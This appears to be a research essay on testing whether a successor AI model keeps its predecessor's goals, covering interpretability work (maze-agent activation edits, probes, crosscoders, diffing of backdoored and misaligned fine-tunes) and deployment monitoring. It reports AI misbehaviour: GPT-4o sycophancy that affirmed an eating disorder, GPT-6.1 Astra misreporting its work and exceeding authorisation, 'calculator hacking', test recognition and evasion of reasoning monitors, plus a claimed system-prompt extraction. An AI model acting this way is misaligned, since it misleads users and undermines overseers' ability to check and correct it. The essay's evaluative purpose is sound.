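*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

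The researchers first tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two split at some point. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or the fork. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. That distance would not matter to a mouse that planned its route around the walls, so Mini and colleagues suggest that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit.

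They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. In eleven of these channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was.

To test whether the mouse used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been near zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they probably affect the mouse's choice in some other way too.

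The researchers also tried a much smaller edit, setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position in its channel.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose each square in turn as the target, and scored how strongly the edited mouse favoured the direct route there. If the route has t steps and the mouse takes the right step each time with probabilities π₁, …, πₜ, the score is

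(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t).

On 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. These are averages per step, so a score of 0.647 means about a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move, and 0.695 means about 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square steered the mouse better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

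Another experiment suggests that the eleven channels encode something closer to a belief than to a goal. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with the cheese present, subtracted those with the cheese absent, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse ran, it went for the cheese less often, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector did not make the mouse go for the cheese more often.

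The channels therefore seem to carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, and a mouse that wanted to avoid cheese would need the same information. The edit to a single activation does show that the rest of the network uses that location as a destination. But the researchers didn't isolate the part of the network that makes it a destination, which an examiner would most want to compare with the corresponding part of a successor model.

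### A language model that walks through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes on gpt-oss-20b. The model received a text map of a small grid and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The prompt stated the goal, so the study examines how a model represents a goal it has been given, not one it acquired in training.

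The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. When a grid had a key but no door, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

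They next trained probes to predict what was on each square of the grid, using only the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified 39.1% of squares and a small neural network 75.7%. Even on the largest grids, the predicted position of the goal was on average less than two squares from the true one.

These decoded maps may help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. In those cases, the model may have been moving sensibly toward the place where it represented the goal.

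I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. There are only four moves, and often two are equally good, so a mistaken move can easily fit a slightly misplaced goal by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), so some of the differences between the two grids are probably the probe's errors rather than the model's beliefs.

The interventions were less encouraging. The researchers took activations from a grid in which the goal or the agent had moved and patched them into the original run. Patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. The probes may have read a by-product that the model doesn't use to choose its move, or the other layers may have supplied the original information again. Patching all the layers at once did change the move, but replacing every layer's activations for the whole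 description of the grid amounts to giving the model a different grid, so this result is little evidence of where the model represents the goal. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal question open.

The timing of a measurement also matters. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe for the next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. If a successor did the same work slightly earlier or later, an examiner who compared the two versions at a single moment could mistake the change in timing for a lost representation.

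### Measuring how similar two sets of activations are

To compare an old version of a model with its successor, researchers can run both on the same inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. Let R be the old version's table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let R′ be the successor's. Subtracting R from R′ is rarely useful, because the order of the units is arbitrary and two networks can spread the same information over their units in different ways.

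Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than 30 measures that try to get round this. One of them, orthogonal Procrustes, first lines the tables up as well as possible:

distance = minimum over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖.

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection, including a reordering of the units, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which pairs of inputs each network represents as similar. Every measure ignores some differences, and the choice of measure decides which:

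| Measure | Reordered units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any reversible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching distance | Ignores | Detects | Ignores | Detects |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Ignores | Ignores | Detects | Detects |
| CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Detects |
| Mean canonical correlation | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

A similarity measure is useless if it ignores too many differences between networks. For example, a measure that ignores every reversible linear change can rate unrelated networks as identical when a layer has more units than there are test inputs.

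Even a sensible choice can miss a change of goal. Suppose a courier's network has two units in some layer, and retraining swaps what they track:

| Option | Old unit 1 | Old unit 2 | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forge signals | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Faster route | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The Procrustes distance is 0 because reordering the units turns one table into the other. If the next layer has swapped its connections to match, the new courier makes the same choices as the old one. But if the next layer still picks the option with the highest value in unit 1, the old courier takes the faster route and the new one forges signals. The distance can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how the next layer uses the units.

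A large distance is no more conclusive than a small one. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can give similar outputs while relying on dissimilar representations, so we shouldn't expect measures of outputs to agree with measures of activations. Rare inputs also have little effect on the distance.

### Finding what changed with crosscoders

Model diffing compares the internal activations of two models to find what differs between them, which a similarity score doesn't show. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to programmers reviewing only the changed lines in a new version of a program. They hope it will reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. They also report that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise evaluations over the course of training.

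One tool for this is the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of concepts for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how it works. For an input x, each dictionary entry j has an activity fⱼ(x), which is zero for most entries. The entry also has a separate list of numbers, or direction, for each model. The crosscoder tries to rebuild both models' activations from the same activities:

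old activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(old) + a constant,

new activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(new) + a constant.

If the old model has no use for an entry, the entry's old direction should shrink to length zero. Researchers therefore score each entry by

½ · (1 + (new length − old length) / the larger length).

A score near 1 suggests that a concept is found only in the new model, a score near 0 suggests that it is found only in the old model, and a score near 0.5 suggests that both models share it.

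#### Concepts that only look new

Minder and colleagues found that the original training method can make shared concepts look new. The method keeps most activities at zero with a penalty proportional to each entry's activity and the lengths of its two directions.

Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the new model's activations and 0.4 to the old model's, and its activity is 1. With a penalty of 1 per unit of length, the crosscoder picks lengths n and o to minimise

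(1 − n)² + (0.4 − o)² + n + o.

The best choice is n = 0.5 and o = 0, which gives a score of 1. The concept then looks entirely new, although the true contributions would give a score of 0.8. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can happen even if a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared entry with a length of 1 in each model has a total penalty of 2, and so do two separate entries of length 1, one for each model. The penalty doesn't favour the shared entry, and the crosscoder may learn two separate entries instead, which makes it look as if one concept disappeared and another arrived.

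The researchers trained a crosscoder of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after Google turned it into a chatbot. It labelled 3,176 entries as unique to the chatbot. When the researchers checked how well each entry explained the earlier model's activations, they found that most had one of the two problems.

An alternative called BatchTopK has no penalty on length. It allows only a fixed number of entries to be active, so using two for one concept wastes a place. This method almost eliminated the artifacts. The entries still unique to the chatbot responded to things like false information, personal questions and several different reasons for refusing a request.

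#### Narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders also have a weakness similar to the problem with frequency-weighted agreement. They minimise the average error, so they use their limited entries for common concepts. Suppose leaving out a shared concept causes an error of 1 on one token in ten, and leaving out a changed concept causes an error of 5 on one token in 100,000. The first omission adds 0.1 to the average error and the second adds only 0.00005, even if the changed concept is what makes a courier forge signals.

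*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the crosscoder to models fine-tuned on one narrow task. It reserves 80% of its dictionary for differences between the original and fine-tuned models, and must predict the gap between their activations from those entries alone. To make the gap easier to find, the original model answers 100,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers.

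The method was tested on ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Other researchers had given these models false beliefs, a secret word to conceal, emergent misalignment or a subliminally learned preference. In each case, the method found dictionary entries that changed the relevant behaviour when used to steer the model, which earlier crosscoders had failed to do. It did about as well as the best methods that don't use a dictionary.

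The entries are mostly themes and styles. In a model with emergent misalignment, one entry responded to sexualised role-play, manipulation and risky investments. In the model with the subliminal preference, one responded to cats together with levels, points and scores. These entries are useful to a developer who didn't know what the fine-tuning had done. But as in the earlier experiments on subliminal learning, an entry for cats doesn't show whether the model prefers them.

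#### Different architectures

A successor may also have a different architecture, with layers of different sizes and a different tokenizer. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary into shared entries and entries specific to each model, and used the specific entries to rebuild only that model's activations.

They first tried this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Their crosscoder found more of those 102 than the standard one did, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive to one model. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

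The researchers then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Qwen had its own entry for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics. Llama had an entry for American exceptionalism. Adding it made the model assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no effect the researchers could interpret. In a second comparison, between gpt-oss-20b and a DeepSeek model, they found that gpt-oss-20b had an entry controlling whether it refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

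### Where goals and representations come apart

A successor model can keep a representation but use it differently. Kassem and colleagues cite a study of emergent misalignment in which Wang and co-authors controlled the behaviour through directions present in both the original and the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had made these existing directions reliably active.

The maze agent could fail in the same way. If someone retrained the mouse to run away from cheese, it could keep all eleven channels. Making the same edit to those channels in both versions would expose the change, because the original mouse would walk towards the marked square and the retrained mouse would walk away from it.

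Conversely, a successor can encode an old disposition in a new way. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter its users, found the closest entries in a dictionary shared with Qwen, and combined those entries' directions in Qwen. Steering with the result made Qwen flatter people in a strikingly similar way. The dictionary served as the translation τ that the standard requires.

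This result shows that both models can flatter, but not that they are equally inclined to. Also, when a translation fails, an examiner can't tell whether the successor has lost the disposition or the translation is poor. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a second translation, a direct linear map between the two models. When they used it to transfer entries that belonged to one model, many lost their effect. The other model may lack those concepts, or it may encode them in a way no linear map can capture.

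The standard is hardest to apply to a network that has no single goal to preserve. Mini and colleagues concluded that their mouse pursues several goals depending on the situation. In a separate experiment, they found that adding another vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, and that they could subtract the cheese vector at the same time without either edit disrupting the other.

A successor could keep the cheese channels and the pull towards the corner, but go for the cheese only within five steps, where the old mouse would go for it within fifteen. The new mouse would end up in the corner far more often, even though each representation had survived. For a system like this, the examiner also has to compare the rule that determines which goal takes over.

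### The argument that nobody can measure goals objectively

These studies assume that a system's goals can be found. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that they can't, at least not in a form that anyone can measure objectively.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly argue that we have to choose how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can always add another condition to our description of its goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far will usually fit the description with or without it. Rajcic and Søgaard think that nothing in the mouse determines how detailed the description should be.

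Behavioural measures of goal-directedness have difficulty with cases where every move leads to the same result. One such measure, by MacDermott and co-authors, counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it optimises for that goal. In these cases random wandering is as good as any other strategy, so the assumption doesn't help us predict what the system will do. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, and argue that whether the mouse counts as seeking the hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

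They think looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and part of what a goal is about may lie outside the system. They also cite El-Gaby and co-authors, who found brain cells in real mice that track progress through a task. An animal that works like this may not need to represent the goal itself.

To support the argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

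That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. The classifier received raw weights, and networks with very different weights can compute the same function. The successful probes in other studies read activations. A network that sorts points into two groups also probably has no goal, so failing to find one is weak evidence about an agent that plans a route.

The argument about detail is much stronger, but it weakens a claim about what a system's goal is more than a claim that the goal has changed. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the surveyor's ruler, and no ruler gives the one true length. Two surveyors with the same ruler can still agree, and they can find out whether the coast has moved since the last survey. Similarly, an examiner can list possible goals, such as reaching cheese, reaching anything yellow and reaching the corner, and test both versions against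 the same list.

Results from interventions depend less on the observer. If editing one activation sends the mouse to a different square, anyone who repeats the edit will see the same thing, whatever they think a goal is. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from systems with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal.

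Rajcic and Søgaard could rightly answer that somebody still has to choose the list of goals to measure against. An examiner whose list included "deliver the parcel" but didn't distinguish delivery to the doorstep from delivery to the customer would miss a change from one to the other. They also say that they are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions. Such tools may be enough for deciding whether to release a successor.

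### What a usable test would require

To find out whether the maze agent still has the same goals after retraining, developers would first have to specify which goals they want to tell apart and use mazes where those goals lead to different places.

Researchers would then have to identify nearly all the structures that matter in the old version, and show that they had done so. The edits to the eleven channels don't show this, because the real cheese still steered the mouse better than the edits did. A successor could keep those channels and change the other parts that track the cheese.

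Next, researchers would need a translation between the two networks. They would have to settle on it before testing the goals, because otherwise they could probably adjust it until the versions matched. They could fit the translation on ordinary mazes and check it on something uncontroversial, such as where the walls are.

With this translation, researchers could make corresponding edits in both networks and compare where each mouse ends up, not its individual moves. They would need to include edits that should change nothing, such as patches from mazes with the cheese in the same place. They would also need to check whether the same situations make each mouse switch between the cheese and the corner.

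Researchers could attempt all of this for a mouse in a maze, but in Arghal and colleagues' language model they would get stuck trying to find the structures that matter, because patching a single layer never changed a move.

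## Observation of model updates in public use

Developers regularly replace language models that millions of people use, although they can't yet find the structures that would show whether a model's goals have changed. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company instead runs fixed tests for known failures and tracks the results from one model to the next. It also monitors models in training and in use, and has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment.

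All of these methods look at behaviour on a limited set of inputs, as the second standard does, but they don't require the new model to behave like the old one, because updates are meant to change behaviour. OpenAI checks whether the new model behaves acceptably and whether known problems have got worse, not whether its goals are the same.

### The 2023 study of drift in ChatGPT

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI had updated without changing its name. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version got 2.4%, which looked like a severe loss of ability.

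The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "not prime". When they tested composite numbers, the March version usually called those prime too, while the June version usually called every number composite. The model's default answer had changed, and neither version had shown much ability to test for primes.

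They made a similar objection to the study's programming test. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as code without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

When Chen and his co-authors later added composite numbers to the test, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. So the update had made GPT-4 less useful for this task, but the scores couldn't show whether it had lost an ability or stopped using one, and they would be even weaker evidence about its goals.

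### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT began praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

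OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model got through review. (Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the behaviour felt slightly off |
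| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The metrics looked good, so OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Its safety tests hadn't found a problem either, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, while this update put ordinary users asking for advice at risk.

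The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem when combined. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.5, the honest reply has the higher total, 1.05 to 0.95. Two teams then each test a change that raises this weight by 0.2. With either change alone, the honest reply still has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.13. With both, the weight is 0.9 and the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.31 to 1.25.

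The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the model would be expected to get high ratings in the trial too.

#### What users could and couldn't observe

By Sunday, April 27, after days of public use, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, a problem the tests had missed. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring that version was easy because the company still had it, but this didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

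ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No pre-release test could match that range of people and problems, and some of the conversations had real consequences. The flattery was also common and easy to recognise. If the update had instead made the model do something harmful once in ten million conversations, users might have encountered it many times without anyone connecting the cases.

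Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model's sycophancy conflicted with OpenAI's published guidelines, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal of pleasing people. The model could also have been following an instruction, agreeing out of habit or playing an agreeable character.

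Outsiders couldn't even tell how much the system prompt contributed to the model's behavior. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. OpenAI blamed training, though it also said that editing the system prompt had reduced much of the harm. Its report doesn't describe an experiment that changed only the prompt or only the weights, and users couldn't run one.

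#### Changes to the review process

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to the judgement of hands-on testers, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the difference to be small.

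Some of this is visible in how OpenAI later handled updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on October 7, 2026, is a separate safety document for an update to two existing models. It has sections on whether the models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users about obstacles in their work.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A sycophancy test guards against a repeat of April 2025, but the next update may fail in a way that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI researchers have tried to deal with this by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

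1. They draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast.
4. If OpenAI releases the model, the same graders measure the rates in actual use.

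For example, GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.8 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate would rise with GPT-5.4 but underestimated the increase, predicting 25.1 when the rate after release was 39.0.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on nine kinds of prohibited content. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7. Counting smaller changes too, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

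Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change could also get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than that assumption, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Categories with changes this large matter most for deciding whether a successor behaves differently.

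Williams and colleagues finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They then found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures, so they don't treat their method's advantage over the usual test as confirmed.

#### A fairer comparison between versions

Developers can replay the same conversations with two models and compare their responses. Counting misbehaviour in ordinary use before and after an update doesn't separate the effect of the new model from changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may account for some of this.

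The method also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would therefore be less able to adjust its behaviour in simulated conversations.

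The forecasts concern how often models misbehave, but two models can misbehave at the same rate in different conversations. Similarly, a compressed model can be as accurate as the original while giving different answers to some questions. To find out whether a successor had kept its predecessor's dispositions, someone would have to compare their replies one by one.

#### Rare failures and new uses

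The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment.

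The audit did better at discovering this behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of that release. This is one success with a fairly common failure, and they regard it as limited evidence that the audit would find other failures.

Rare failures are much harder to detect. The researchers point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing at least one case would be about 10%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling, but this wouldn't help if the old conversations contain nothing that triggers the failure.

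That could easily happen when a new model can do new things, because the conversations come from people using the old model. If a courier has just become able to forge signals, its past records contain no occasions when it could have forged one. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do, and a self-improving AI might make such jumps repeatedly.

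The simulation of ChatGPT also covers only the next reply, and it leaves out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Agents that edit files and send requests need to be tested in a simulated environment, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. Once that model had access to the original code and past tool responses, an AI judge could no longer reliably tell the imitation from the real thing.

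Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because they don't have OpenAI's conversations. They could instead use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. To check their forecasts, outsiders would still need OpenAI to tell them how often the released model misbehaved.

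### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model release because of its test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

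Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was also less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The persistence may itself increase that risk, because a model that gives up less easily will run into more of the limits on what it may do. It could then break more of them even if it gives them no less weight than its predecessor did. The published descriptions don't distinguish this possibility from a real change in the model's goals.

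OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety document as saying that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting. It evidently accepts some deterioration if the model as a whole meets its requirements, so a successor can pass its review without keeping every disposition of the model it replaces.

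The same document reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests. Thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he takes similar scores as a sign of falling behind. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its scores will look too good, but noticing a test may not always improve behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how people are overseeing them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In either case, a model's score can change because it has become better or worse at recognising tests, even if it behaves the same way with users.

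### Whether developers compare what is inside

OpenAI's published methods barely address the third standard. The alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users, communicating with other agents and simulated deployment. Another chapter covers how well monitors can detect problems, partly from the model's written reasoning. No section heading in either chapter refers to comparing the model's internal activations with those of an earlier version.

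Anthropic went further in at least one case, when it used model diffing to study Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that work was about how the model came to recognise evaluations, not whether it had the same goals as the Claude model it replaced.

Developers can learn more from a model's written reasoning than from its answers alone, but the reasoning is still output, and the model may learn to leave things out of it. OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning.
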